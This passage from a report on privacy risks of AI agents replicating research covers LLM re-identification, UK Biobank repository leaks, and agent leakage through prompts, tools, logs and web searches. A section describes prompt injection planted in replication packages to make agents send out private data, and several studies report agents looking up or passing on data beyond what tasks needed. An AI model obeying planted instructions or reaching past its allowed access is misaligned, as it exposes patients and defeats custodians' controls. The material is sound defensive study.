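Standard precautions did not work well on these interviews. Wen and Li used software to mask names, places and similar terms in 143 interviews where at least one model had already identified the person. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Telling the models not to identify anyone cut their average success rate from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already retrieved it. On the original versions of these interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified the person 42% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, did so 95% of the time at its highest setting. GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even when it was new, so the gap overstates a year's progress. Everyone behind the interviews had also posted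 about themselves on Reddit and linked to a public web page, which most hospital patients have not done.

None of these experiments used a coded hospital file, and the month of someone's operation is seldom on the public web. An agent has little to search for if a patient has left no trace online, so the danger is greater for patients who have written about their illness or whose accident made the local news. Cheap searches also undermine any safeguard that relies on re-identification taking effort. At $2.24 each, one attempt on every admission in the hospital's file would cost about $27,000. Custodians also cannot count on AI companies to refuse such work, since two of the five best performers in Wen and Li's test were models that anyone can download.

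### Other reasons to keep data closed

Some data are confidential for commercial or contractual reasons. The databases behind the finance replications are commercial products, and a public copy could destroy much of their value. Statistical offices also hold records about businesses and farms that competitors would like to see. UK Biobank's contract forbids researchers from passing data to any unauthorised third party, whether or not that party could identify anyone.

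Data can also harm a group without exposing any of its members. Rocher and Morley recall that in 2024 a team promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data. Such a team needs only averages for different ethnic groups, so neither removing names nor k-anonymity would stop it. Agents that can devise and run new analyses with little effort would make this kind of misuse easier. Minority ethnic groups are also already among the least willing to share health data. Rocher and Morley warn that if distrust leads more of their members to withdraw, medical tools built on the remaining records may serve these groups worse.

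Custodians withhold other data that describe nobody because readers could misuse them. Measurements of how mutations help a virus spread could guide vaccine design, but they could also help someone make a more dangerous virus. Re-identification research can also be misused. Thees and colleagues withheld their code and prompts because others could use them to target real people. Wen and Li are keeping their interviews private and designing a hosted service where researchers could run evaluations under controlled access. A similar service could let approved scientists check a pathogen study without making its data public.

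### Whether the data go where people expected

People may object to how their data are used even when nobody can identify them. A patient might be glad for cancer researchers to study her records but not want an insurer to have them. Under the theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy if it fits the legitimate norms of its setting. Bailie and Gong describe five features that determine whether it fits: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the conditions attached, such as consent or permitted uses.

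Many data custodians use a more practical scheme called the Five Safes, which dates from work at the UK's Office for National Statistics in 2003. They check whether the researchers are trustworthy (safe people), the purpose is appropriate (safe projects), the computing environment prevents misuse (safe settings), the records are no more revealing than they should be (safe data), and the published results do not expose anyone (safe outputs). Bailie and Gong argue that the scheme applies contextual integrity to statistics, with safe people as the recipients, safe data and outputs as the type of information, and safe projects and settings as conditions on its use.

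This reading helps answer a common criticism of the Five Safes, that nobody knows how to add five different risks together. Custodians often accept riskier access for a project of great public value. That value does not make a leak less likely, so the decision makes sense as a judgement about whether the use is appropriate rather than as a risk calculation. The theory does not supply an estimate of how likely a leak is, so the custodian still has to make one.

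Bailie and Gong treat the transfer of data from a custodian to researchers as separate from the later release of results to the public. If a researcher uses an agent that runs on a company's servers, the data are also transferred to the company, and a custodian who vets only the researcher could easily miss this.

### Whether a replicating agent fits participants' consent

Suppose a journal wants an agent to reproduce a heart disease study that used UK Biobank data. The participants joined between 2006 and 2010 and agreed that academic and commercial researchers around the world could use their data for health-related research in the public interest. Such broad consent is meant to cover methods that do not yet exist, even though the participants are unlikely to have had AI agents in mind. Checking a finding about heart disease serves the purpose they agreed to, and the agent would use the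 same data as the original study.

UK Biobank approves each project separately and treats any other use of the data as out of scope, even for other health research. The journal's checkers would therefore need their own approval, whether or not they used an agent. If the agent ran on an outside company's servers, that company would receive the data too.

In *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, Inoue (2026) discusses the discovery in April 2026 that people were offering UK Biobank data for sale online. Inoue sees the problem as the movement of data beyond approved research governance, and does not object to data sharing, commercial involvement or international collaboration as such. By that standard, an agent that an approved researcher runs inside UK Biobank's own platform fits participants' consent about as well as any other statistical software. It would not fit that consent if it sent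 participants' rows to a company that UK Biobank has not approved.

The patients in the hospital study are a harder case because they gave their information to get treatment and may never have volunteered for research. In *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), the British campaign group medConfidential complains that some people see AI as an excuse to use NHS records without regard to patients, whose choices are "being worked around rather than honoured". The document covers research uses of AI in general, including a model trained on patient records, but the complaint would apply equally to an agent that reran the hospital study against patients' stated wishes.

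Many patients would presumably welcome a check on whether weekend discharges are safe, but that is a guess. Bailie and Gong suggest that custodians use interviews and surveys with short scenarios to find out which uses of data people accept, and a custodian could ask about replication by AI agents in the same way. Misjudging what people accept can end a project. Rocher and Morley give the example of Care.data, a planned database of English patients' records that collapsed in 2016 after privacy concerns led 1.5 million people to opt out of uses beyond their direct care.

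## Files that a replication leaves behind

An agent can expose patients by saving their records in a folder that somebody later publishes. The files do no harm while they stay on a protected machine, but journals and funders increasingly want researchers to publish the material behind their results, and some researchers have accidentally released participants' records while doing so.

### How ordinary files carry records

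After the run on the hospital study, the working folder holds the original admissions file and at least one cleaned version. These files reveal the most, but they are also the easiest to spot, because a table of 12,000 patients is hard to mistake for code. A careful checker may also save the rows that the cleaning script dropped, to see whether dropping them was correct. That table is much shorter, but many of the patients in it are there because their records are unusual.

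Notebooks are easier to overlook. A notebook, such as a Jupyter notebook, stores blocks of code together with whatever each block printed when it last ran. If an agent prints five rows of patient data to check the date format, those rows become part of the file, and anyone who uploads the notebook to share the code also shares the patient data. UK Biobank's *Repository Management Best Practices for Sensitive Data* tells researchers to clear a notebook's outputs before saving it to a code repository.

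Statistical software can also store data in places where few people would look. When a session ends, the statistical language R can save everything in memory to a file called .RData, which many file browsers hide because its name starts with a dot. Some tools cache intermediate results so that a slow script can skip steps next time, and the cache may contain the whole patient table in a format that a text search cannot read. The results of R's standard regression functions include a copy of the data used, so a saved regression that appears to hold only a few coefficients may also hold the age, diagnosis and outcome of every patient in the analysis.

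A PDF or SVG chart with one point per patient can store each point as a pair of coordinates, from which a reader can often recover the original values. Interactive charts usually contain the underlying numbers, sometimes including details that appear only when the reader points at a dot. File names can also reveal sensitive data. If an agent names each patient's chart after the patient number and diagnosis, that name might remain in a folder listing after someone deletes the chart.

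Deleting a file may not remove it from a code repository either. Most researchers who share code use Git, a program that records a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. If one commit includes the patient file and the next deletes it, the file disappears from the current version but stays in the history, and anyone who copies the repository normally gets the history too. UK Biobank therefore advises researchers to treat a private repository as if it were public from the first day. When they publish, they can copy the clean files into a new repository and leave the history behind. UK Biobank also warns against a Git command that adds every changed file in the folder at once, because it can pick up data the researcher never meant to include.

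A human researcher can produce all of these files, but an agent may produce more of them because some developers set it up to save every output.

### The UK Biobank leaks

The best-documented leaks of this kind involve UK Biobank. From 2012 the charity let approved researchers download de-identified data to their own systems. Journals often required these researchers to publish their code so that others could check it. Some of them accidentally published part or all of a dataset when they meant to upload only code, according to the Guardian's investigation, reprinted in Lead Pakistan's *Confidential health records from UK BioBank project exposed online*.

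Collins told participants that UK Biobank first found their data in an online repository in 2022, had the researcher remove it, and reminded all approved researchers of the rules. That October, UK Biobank's *Use of 3rd party code-sharing repositories (e.g. GitHub)* (2022) warned that data could leak if the analysis code included or referred to them. Leaks still became more common during 2025, which UK Biobank links to journals encouraging researchers to use online repositories. UK Biobank suspended access for a major US university after finding that one of its researchers had been careless with the data.

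UK Biobank's oversight committee describes how data is usually exposed in its June 2026 report. A researcher posts analysis code to a public site such as GitHub, and the code "drags up underlying data". Other people can then copy the data, whether or not UK Biobank knows about it.

Estimates of the scale depend on what people count. Luc Rocher, a privacy researcher who criticised UK Biobank in the BMJ, tracks the legal notices the charity sends to GitHub to have material removed. By April 2026 he had counted 110, covering 197 repositories and 170 developers. UK Biobank says about 500 repositories have been removed. The campaign group's *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* refers to more than 500 postings of participants' data.

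The two totals differ partly because the charity can ask a researcher directly to delete a repository. It appears to send legal notices only when it cannot identify the user. Many of the developers in Rocher's count may therefore never have had permission to use the data, and may have copied them from someone who did.

A takedown notice is a claim under US copyright law that a site is hosting the sender's material. The host usually removes the material without checking its contents, so a notice is good evidence that UK Biobank objected to a file but does not prove that the file held participants' records. Some of the files could be results, or lists of participant codes without health information. Many notices name specific files rather than whole repositories, which gives some idea of the contents, and about a quarter of these files appear to be genetic data. But notices seldom state how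 many people a file describes or whether anyone downloaded it. The Guardian's match with a volunteer's record is stronger evidence of exposure because its reporters examined the data themselves.

Collins says only a small proportion of researchers made this mistake. There are more than 20,000 approved scientists, so 500 repositories would be about one for every 40. The share of scientists who leaked data is probably lower, since one person can own several repositories and some belonged to outsiders. But a few leaks can still do a lot of damage when a single file, like the one the Guardian used, covers most of the participants.

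Copies of the data can remain online after a repository is removed. UK Biobank also had to get data taken down from a website that archives public code. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before the charity moved most research onto its own platform in 2024, and around 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies after their contracts ended. The committee's main remedy is to reduce the number of downloaded copies. Researchers who can analyse the data only on the platform will have no local file to publish by mistake.

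UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* now also requires researchers to check their old repositories for participant data, and anyone who breaks the rules risks a permanent ban. The committee behind the June review was asked to investigate the attempted sale of data in April. medConfidential complains that the earlier postings were left outside the review's terms of reference, although the committee did discuss them as a continuing risk.

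### Scans of published datasets

Unlike UK Biobank's researchers, who had signed a contract not to publish the data, authors who deposit open data do so on purpose, and sometimes don't notice that people in the file are identifiable. *Privacy Protection in the Era of Open Science* (2022) measured how often this happens in psychology by examining 2,169 datasets shared with articles in three journals between 2011 and 2019. In 114 (5.3%), individuals were readily identifiable from names, email or IP addresses, birth dates, or combinations such as a ZIP code with initials and other personal details. Another 94 (4.3%) contained demographic information that posed some risk.

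Of these 208 datasets, 110 also held information that European data protection law treats as sensitive, such as health or religion. Simple precautions would have prevented most of the problems without making the data less useful. In *How to protect privacy in open data*, Wicherts, Klein and colleagues (2022) urge researchers to check the re-identification risk before sharing a file.

*Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* found much less exposure in brain-imaging data. It applied statistical privacy tools to the demographic and clinical information in eight datasets and found that two of the 3,662 participants (0.05%) were potentially identifiable. This rate is not directly comparable with the psychology study's, which counted datasets rather than people. A dataset with a column of email addresses counts once in the psychology study, however many people it exposes.

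These leaks matter for automated replication, even though no agent caused them, because large projects download packages in bulk and nobody is likely to read each data file first. If 5.3% of the 4,452 economics packages that Schwartz and colleagues processed had contained data on readily identifiable people, the project would have copied about 236 such packages. The true number could be far lower, because many economics papers use no individual records and some journals screen their packages.

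The American Economic Association (AEA) is one publisher that checks replication packages for personal information. The AEA Data Editor's *What to do when PII is detected in a replication package?* (2026) explains that staff search the packages manually or with partly automated checks, and that authors must declare that nobody in the data is identifiable. Some personal information still gets through. In one example, the authors forgot to remove respondents' own words about who looks after their child while they are at work. In another, the file contained respondents' IP addresses. The data editor does not say how often this happens.

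### Keeping files and removing them

Someone checking a reproduction wants every intermediate file, because the files show where two analyses began to differ. In the hospital study, a saved table from each stage would lead the checker to the line of code that wrongly dropped the 300 adults. But protecting the data means keeping as few of these files as possible, since every extra table is another copy that someone could publish or steal.

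Journals have mostly favoured keeping published data and code. The AEA's *Policy on Revisions of Data and Code Deposits* keeps published packages available permanently unless they infringe privacy or copyright. Even then, authors may not simply delete the package. The archive first blocks downloads of the old version, and the authors prepare a new one that omits the personal data but must keep all the code. Ideally, they also place the original data in a separate restricted archive, where an institution rather than the authors decides who gets access.

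If the analysis does not need the personal details, the authors can leave them out. Otherwise, they may be able to replace the details with meaningless codes, or with artificial data that let the program run but may give the wrong results. The new package must explain what changed. People who qualify for access can still check the study, but a team that downloaded thousands of packages before the correction would still have the old file unless someone told them to delete it.

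*You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of leaks in archives of scientific manuscripts, warns that users often fail to realise how permanent such records are. A patient whose diagnosis leaks has no remedy equivalent to changing a leaked password. Even when that remedy is available, many people never use it. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested passwords and access keys that had leaked and still worked in 2022, and found that 64% were still valid in January 2026.

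One compromise is to keep the raw hospital file in one protected place and save the script that produces each intermediate table, but not the tables. The agent can record a checksum for each table, a short code computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. An approved checker could then rebuild a table and confirm that it matches the one the agent used. This takes more effort than opening a saved file, and a different software version may write the same table slightly differently and produce a false mismatch. People without access to the raw data could inspect the code but not the records of the patients it excluded.

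### Whether agents are more careless than people

Human researchers caused the UK Biobank leaks, and the first known case dates from 2022, before coding agents were in common use. The psychology datasets are older. These cases show that ordinary research files can expose people, but not that an agent would make the same mistakes.

Those who expect agents to do worse than people argue that agents produce more material faster, and that people read less of it. There is some evidence that agents produce more. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared 41 commits by the agent OpenHands with 58 by people working on the same projects. The agent's commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for the human commits. *Agent or Human?* (2026) found that Claude Code and Copilot changed more lines per file than people did, while Cursor showed no clear difference. A typical Claude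 Code commit also had a 73-word description, compared with 10 words for a human commit. Git keeps these descriptions in the project's history.

All of this concerns general software rather than research data. It is reasonable to infer that a reviewer will miss more in a larger change, but neither comparison measured how carefully people read the agents' work.

GitGuardian's figures come closer to measuring carelessness. The company, which sells tools for finding leaked passwords and keys, scanned public GitHub commits throughout 2025. It reports that 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code contained a leaked credential, compared with 1.5% of all commits. But Claude Code's monthly rate fell from a peak of 31 credentials per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, to 13 per 1,000 in December, about the same as the human rate.

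The yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent. Even in the worst month, 31 credentials per 1,000 commits means that at most 3.1% of commits contained one, so the yearly average cannot exceed 3.1%. GitGuardian presumably calculated the two figures differently. The monthly figures still suggest that agents were worse than people for part of the year and then caught up. GitGuardian credits better models or better working habits around them, but its data cannot separate the two.

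Credentials are also easier to recognise than patient records, because many access keys have a distinctive format while a table of ages and diagnosis codes looks like any other. Agents that have learned to avoid leaking keys may therefore still leak patient data. GitGuardian adds that developers decide what to publish and can override an agent's warnings, so some of these leaks are also human mistakes.

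*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* found that developers reversed Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. That may be a sign of better code, but it is little evidence of better privacy, because a patient table in the wrong folder does not make a program fail. Developers have no reason to reverse the commit until they notice the data.

AI-built software has exposed personal data in at least one case. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) reports that Claroc found more than 35,000 apps made with Grok Build that anyone could open without signing in. The apps were not replication projects. Without a similar search of apps written by people, the number does not show that AI makes such exposure more likely.

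Defenders of automation reply that an agent can check its own folder before anyone publishes it. At the end of each run, it could open every notebook, look inside saved models and search the whole Git history, a tedious job that people often skip. UK Biobank already uses AI agents to inspect public repositories for participant data, so the task is feasible, but UK Biobank has not published how many leaks the agents miss or how often they raise false alarms. The agents also scan repositories within 24 hours after they go public, which leaves time for someone to copy the files. It is safer for a replicating agent to check files before uploading them and withhold any it cannot read.

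## What leaves the machine while the agent works

Text that an agent sends to a model provider leaves the machine during the run, before anyone has decided what to release. A file that stays in the working folder exposes nobody unless someone publishes or steals it. The most capable models mostly run on their providers' servers, while the program that carries out their commands runs on the researcher's computer. The model can work only with its context, which is the text that the program sends it, so everything in the context has reached the provider.

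### One debugging exchange

A journal might run the agent checking the hospital study on its own computer, with the model in the cloud. The model sends the program a command to run the cleaning script. The script reads all 12,000 rows on the journal's computer, so no patient data have left it yet. Then the script stops with an error because it cannot turn "14/03/1951" into a date. The program sends the model the error message, which contains that patient's date of birth.

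To check the date format, the model issues a command to print the first five rows of the file. The program runs it and sends back the output, which includes five patients' birth dates, postcodes, diagnoses and admission dates. The dates put the day before the month, so the model corrects the script. On the next run, 40 rows still fail. The program sends those to the model too, and the model adds a rule for years entered with only their last two digits. The third run succeeds, and the regression matches the published table.

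The provider now has rows on up to 45 patients, while the report to the editor mentions only a problem with date formats. Agent programs also commonly resend the whole conversation at each step because the model keeps nothing between calls, so the same rows may leave the machine dozens of times.

Smith, Roff and Brown, in *Protecting confidential data when using AI coding assistants*, consider accidental transmission of this kind the main realistic threat for most researchers. They also list less obvious ways to leak information, such as through code comments and file paths that name a confidential project. Requiring a person to approve every command helps only if that person understands the commands. A researcher who doesn't know the programming language may approve one without realising that it displays confidential records.

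Developers can restrict what the model sees. *InData* (2025), a set of tools for analysing tables with language models, removes the function that samples rows and cuts error messages to 500 characters before the model receives them. Shorter messages limit how much data leaks, but 500 characters can still include a birth date.

Sending a row to a provider is not necessarily disclosure, because people there may never read it. Providers' terms for paying developers typically exclude training on submitted data and limit storage to about 30 days, according to *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026). Smith and colleagues still count storage outside the permitted environment as a leak in itself.

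Some hospitals keep agent traffic inside their own networks. *RESCUE*, which screens records at Boston Children's Hospital for rare diseases, sends all model calls to a service within the hospital's firewall and runs with web browsing and run tracing turned off. *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* describes a system at the University of California, San Francisco, that returns only de-identified or aggregate results to the model. Running the model locally would also avoid sending prompts to a provider.

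### Other channels

When language models only answered questions, a filter on the answer could catch private information. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) argues that agents have no such single checkpoint, because data pass through many steps before the agent answers. It also points out that ordinary files usually have no access rules of their own. A database can hide the postcode column from some users, but an agent that can open a hospital's spreadsheet can read all of it.

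| Channel | What it might carry in the hospital study | Who might receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Printed rows, error messages, file paths | The model provider |
| Tool arguments (the text an agent passes to a tool) | Patients' postcodes, sent to an online mapping service | The company that runs the tool |
| Web searches | A rare diagnosis together with the hospital's name | The search company and anyone who logs its traffic |
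| Messages between agents | Rows that one agent quotes to another | The provider of each agent's model |
| Memory (notes kept for later runs) | A description of an unusual patient | Later users of the same agent |
| Run logs | Anything from the other channels | Anyone who can open the log |

### Tool calls, messages and memory

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) measured several of these channels in *AgentLeak*, using 1,000 scenarios they wrote from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agents had access to 29 sensitive fields but needed only three. For example, booking a follow-up appointment requires the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. They counted a leak whenever an unnecessary field appeared in a channel, even in paraphrase. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed that 94 were leaks.

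The test of tool calls and logs ran 100 scenarios on each of five models. The agents passed unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Such data appeared in the logs more often, because the logs also recorded the models' reasoning. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sensitive data reached the tools in 74% of scenarios and the logs in 85%, but the answers shown to the user across the test contained almost none.

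The main experiment had 4,979 runs in which one agent handed work to another. Sensitive data appeared in 27.2% of final answers, 46.7% of shared memories and 68.8% of message exchanges. Overall, 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, and 41.7% leaked in the messages or memory but not in the final answer. Checking only the final answer would therefore have missed about 60% of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe the 41.7% as the share of violations that such a check would miss, but it is a share of all runs.

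El Yagoubi and colleagues use "leak" to mean that an agent shared more than the task required, and do not claim that an outsider saw the data. If two agents exchange patient rows inside an otherwise closed machine, the rows stay there unless either agent uses a cloud model, in which case they reach the model's provider.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. In a smaller trial of four popular agent frameworks, with no attacker, messages leaked in only 28–35% of runs. In the main experiment, messages leaked in 69.3% of the runs without an attack, so the choice of scenarios probably matters more than the simulated attacks, to which El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference.

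In a separate set of scenarios, filtering the final answer cut leaks in answers from 48% to 1% but left leaks in messages and memory at 31%. Telling the agents to protect privacy reduced leaks to 19% in answers but only to 29% in messages and memory. A prototype that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory cut leaks there from 31.5% to 2.4%, but task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%.

*AgentPrivArena* (2026) also found that privacy instructions had little effect, lowering the average leak rate across five models only from 46.8% to 43.0%. Auditing each action before the agent took it cut the rate to 17.8% under the strictest rules, with almost no loss of helpfulness.

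### What web searches give away

A replicating agent may search the web for an explanation of an error, a missing definition or a second dataset. Queries that are harmless alone can reveal something in combination, which researchers call the mosaic effect. An agent might search for the hospital's name and "weekend discharge", then for a rare injury, then for a local accident on a particular date. Someone who saw all three queries could guess that a victim of the accident is in the patient file.

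*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) used 1,001 research tasks to test whether an agent's web searches can reveal private information. Most of the tasks alternate between a company's private documents and the public web, and the agent needs the answer to one question to search for the next. In one example, an agent searches twice for a retailer's traffic growth in 2020, then includes the figure 15% in a new search. An observer can infer that traffic grew by 15%, although no single query states it.

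The observer in the experiment was another language model, which saw only the agent's web queries, in order. Gurung and colleagues counted a leak if the observer could work out at least part of a private fact. They then trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. One earned rewards only for progress on the task, while the other also lost reward for searches that revealed private information.

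| Training | Tasks fully solved | Runs that leaked | Web queries per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Task success only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Task success and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

The privacy penalty comes from a classifier, a second model trained to estimate the probability *P* that a set of queries reveals private information. For each new batch of queries, the method calculates two costs:

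- direct cost = max(0, *P*(new batch) − 0.5)
- mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(recent queries with the new batch) − max(*P*(recent queries without it), 0.5))

The penalty is the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. If the earlier queries score 0.3, the new batch scores 0.2 and all of them together score 0.9, the direct cost is zero but the mosaic cost is 0.4. The model therefore loses reward for a batch that looks harmless by itself but is revealing when combined with the earlier queries.

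After this training, the model still searched more often than it had at the start, but its queries contained fewer revealing details. It named the company in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3%, down from 17.3%. Instructing the untrained model to avoid revealing queries left the leak rate at 25.5%.

The privacy gain does not depend entirely on the model that judged the leaks. When Gurung and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 as observer and judge on 100 tasks, they found more leaks in all three versions, but the ranking stayed the same. The leak rates were 52.0% before training, 75.7% after training for success alone, and 14.3% after training for both success and privacy.

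The tasks cover only three invented companies, and the observer sees every query, though a real observer might not. Nobody has shown that the training works for health records or for the much larger models that replicators use. The increase in leaks after training for success alone may matter more to replicators, because developers also judge replicating agents mainly by success.

Even when an agent's model runs locally, someone watching the network can see which web domains the agent visits. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that these agents visit 70–140 domains per request, and that an observer can infer the prompt from the pattern of visits.

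### Records read but never mentioned

An agent can also open records it does not need and leave them out of its answer. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, November 2026) tested this in 374,000 trials with five models and 100 synthetic patients. One tool returned names, addresses and other direct identifiers, and two others returned clinical information without them. Some tasks, such as staging kidney disease, needed only the clinical tools. Unique marker values planted in the identifiers showed whether any appeared in the final answer.

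Three models often looked up identities without needing to. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%, excluding a condition that urged the models to use every tool. A strict institutional policy cut these rates to between 1.3% and 6.7%. Depending on the model, 48–93% of the remaining needless lookups left no trace in the answer, and all of those occurred when the user overrode the policy or claimed approval without evidence.

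Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary lookups, and GPT-5.5 made none once its instructions restricted access to identifiers. But under one of the privacy instructions, Claude also skipped 15.4% of the lookups its tasks required.

Checking the final answer cannot detect silent access. A good answer about kidney disease does not need to include the patient's name, so it would read the same whether or not the model had looked the name up. The needless lookups did not clearly improve the answers either. In the hospital study, the editor's report would look the same whether the agent had printed no rows, five rows or the whole file. Only a record of the agent's commands and their output would show how many rows it printed.

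### Secrets in run logs

Session logs are themselves sensitive. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined the logs of 45 real coding sessions from April to October 2026. They found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of the sessions, spread over 1,326 of the 102,233 log records. A stricter search gave 208 matches but only five distinct keys, each appearing about 40 times on average.

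These were software projects, but a log could repeat patient rows in the same way. A leaked key could do more damage than a leaked row. If the agent used a key to download restricted data, anyone who found it in the log might be able to download the same data until someone cancelled the key.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of 635,886 agent sessions from popular public repositories on GitHub, without needing the developers to opt in. The logs include prompts, intermediate reasoning and tool calls. A researcher who runs GitHub's agent in a public repository may therefore publish the session's log without deciding to.

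### Text written by strangers

A replicating agent has to read material written by strangers, including the paper, the package's instructions and the comments in the code. Its language model receives both this material and the user's instructions as text, and cannot always tell them apart. In an attack known as prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a document in the hope that an agent will follow them. Smith and colleagues compare this to a phishing email aimed at software instead of a person.

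Text planted in a hostile package might induce an agent to send out private data if the agent both holds such data and can upload files or search the web. An agent that reads the same package on an otherwise empty machine has no private data to leak.

In the hospital study, the researchers who wrote the package already have the patient file, so they would gain nothing by stealing it from the journal. The risk is to other data the agent can reach. A journal might keep several restricted files on one machine, or a researcher might run a stranger's code on her own confidential records. Smith and colleagues warn that an instruction to stay inside one folder is only text, which a conflicting instruction can override. In a project that processes thousands of packages, a single hostile one could be enough to expose such data.

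There is little evidence on how often such attacks would work in replication. In *AgentLeak*, 79.9% of the attack scenarios exposed at least one sensitive field, but the agents also leaked often without any attack, so this figure does not show how much the attacks added. Lee and colleagues found that needless lookups were 3.6 to 34.6 times as common, depending on the model, when the user made an unsupported claim of approval as when the user made a plain request. They did not test planted text, and a model has more reason to obey a user than a downloaded file. Smith and colleagues mention a real case in which many people downloaded a malicious repository that imitated a popular privacy tool. That case involved people choosing what to download, but replicators also have to choose which packages to trust.

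### How far the findings carry over

Most of these experiments used invented records and tasks from offices or clinics. None measured leaks while an agent replicated a study, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The replication benchmarks largely avoid the problem. Kohler and colleagues skipped papers without usable data, which can be missing because of privacy restrictions, and Nguyen and colleagues took their studies from a research programme that had suitable licences. Lahjouji and Colaco found no benchmark that follows a data agent through a whole job under a single privacy policy. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes a lack of scientific tasks for testing what agents reveal to one another.

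Replicating agents can transmit data. Kubota and colleagues' system sends the first five rows by design, and in the Alzheimer's project whatever the code printed went to GPT-4o. It is unknown how often an agent sends rows when its design does not require it, or how many it sends.

Replicating agents may leak less often than *AgentLeak* found. Its agents handled the sensitive fields as text, whereas a replicating agent can run a regression on 12,000 patients without any of their rows entering its context. *AgentLeak* also tested models from 2024, and some newer ones leak less often. *AskWearables* (2026) compared three ways of giving agents access to fitness-tracker data. Pooled across models, two of the designs leaked in 55.0% and 23.7% of runs, but the three frontier models leaked in at most one of 20 runs under any design.

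Without safeguards, GPT-5.4 leaked data in 33.4% of tasks in *AgentPrivArena*. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea gave three agents 12 routine tasks with no attacker. No agent completed all 12 both correctly and safely. Agents often finished a task but read or shared more data than they should have.

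Replication runs can be long, and the agent might print a row of data each time it repairs its code. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of doing so (an illustrative figure), 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of sending at least one row. A low risk per attempt might therefore not be low for a whole run.

Tests that focus on names and passwords may also miss the information that matters most in research data. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), 12 agents protected explicit identifiers and credentials far better than facts about people's circumstances and behaviour, which make up most of a coded hospital file. It includes only tasks on which another agent had already leaked, so its overall rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Lee and colleagues treated clinical records without identifiers as safe to open, so Claude's perfect score in their test does not show whether it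 would print diagnoses and postcodes to repair a script.

*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) may report the measurement closest to a research analysis. Its agent builds checklists for clinical decisions and sees only variable descriptions and summary statistics. The developers tested whether an attacker could use the record of the agent's tool calls to detect that one patient had been swapped for another. They simulated the agent's choices without a language model and caution that the results do not guarantee privacy. The test therefore examines what summary statistics reveal and does not measure how often an agent prints rows of data.

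There is no human baseline either. Many researchers now ask chatbots for help, and Smith and colleagues believe that researchers paste raw data more readily into a browser chat than anywhere else.

Lee and colleagues' marker method could fill both gaps. Researchers could plant unique values in an invented hospital file, ask several agents to reproduce a study from it, and count the markers that reached the model, the tools and the logs. They could then give the same file to people working with a chatbot and count the markers again.

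## How summary results and trained models reveal individual records

A journal could keep a hospital's patient records out of every prompt, log and shared folder and still expose a patient through the statistics it publishes. Averages, regression coefficients and trained models are all derived from individual records, and a reader can sometimes infer a record from the result.

### Subtracting one result from another

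Suppose 50 people have a mean income of 41,200, and the mean falls to 40,000 when an analyst leaves one of them out. The 50 incomes total 50 × 41,200 = 2,060,000, and the remaining 49 incomes total 49 × 40,000 = 1,960,000, so the person left out earns 100,000. Statisticians call this kind of subtraction differencing. Neither mean reveals anyone's income by itself.

Rounding makes the calculated income less precise. If the analyst rounds both means to the nearest hundred, each could be off by 50, which puts the missing income anywhere between about 95,000 and 105,000. With 12,000 people, the same rounding could make the answer wrong by 1.2 million, too much for the subtraction to be useful. Differencing therefore works best on small groups and on results with many decimal places.

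Replicators often produce such pairs of results. Yang and Reiter (2021), in *Differentially Private Methods for Releasing Results of Stability Analyses*, give the example of a published mean that leaves out one unusually large value. A checker puts the value back to see whether the finding changes. Anyone who knows both means and the sample size can then calculate the omitted value, which may be extreme enough to make the person easy to recognise.

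Differencing is less of a problem when the two samples differ by many people. In the hospital study, a checker might publish the return rate with and without the 300 adults whom the cleaning script wrongly dropped. A reader could work out how many of the 300 returned, but not which ones. If the script had dropped only three adults and all three had returned, the same calculation would reveal each person's outcome.

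### Dropping one record on purpose

Some robustness checks look for the records that most affect a result. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) gives a fast way to approximate which small group of records would change an estimate most if removed, because testing every possible group would take too long. Removing less than 1% of the sample overturned results from several economics papers. Standard errors do not show this fragility, which can persist in very large samples.

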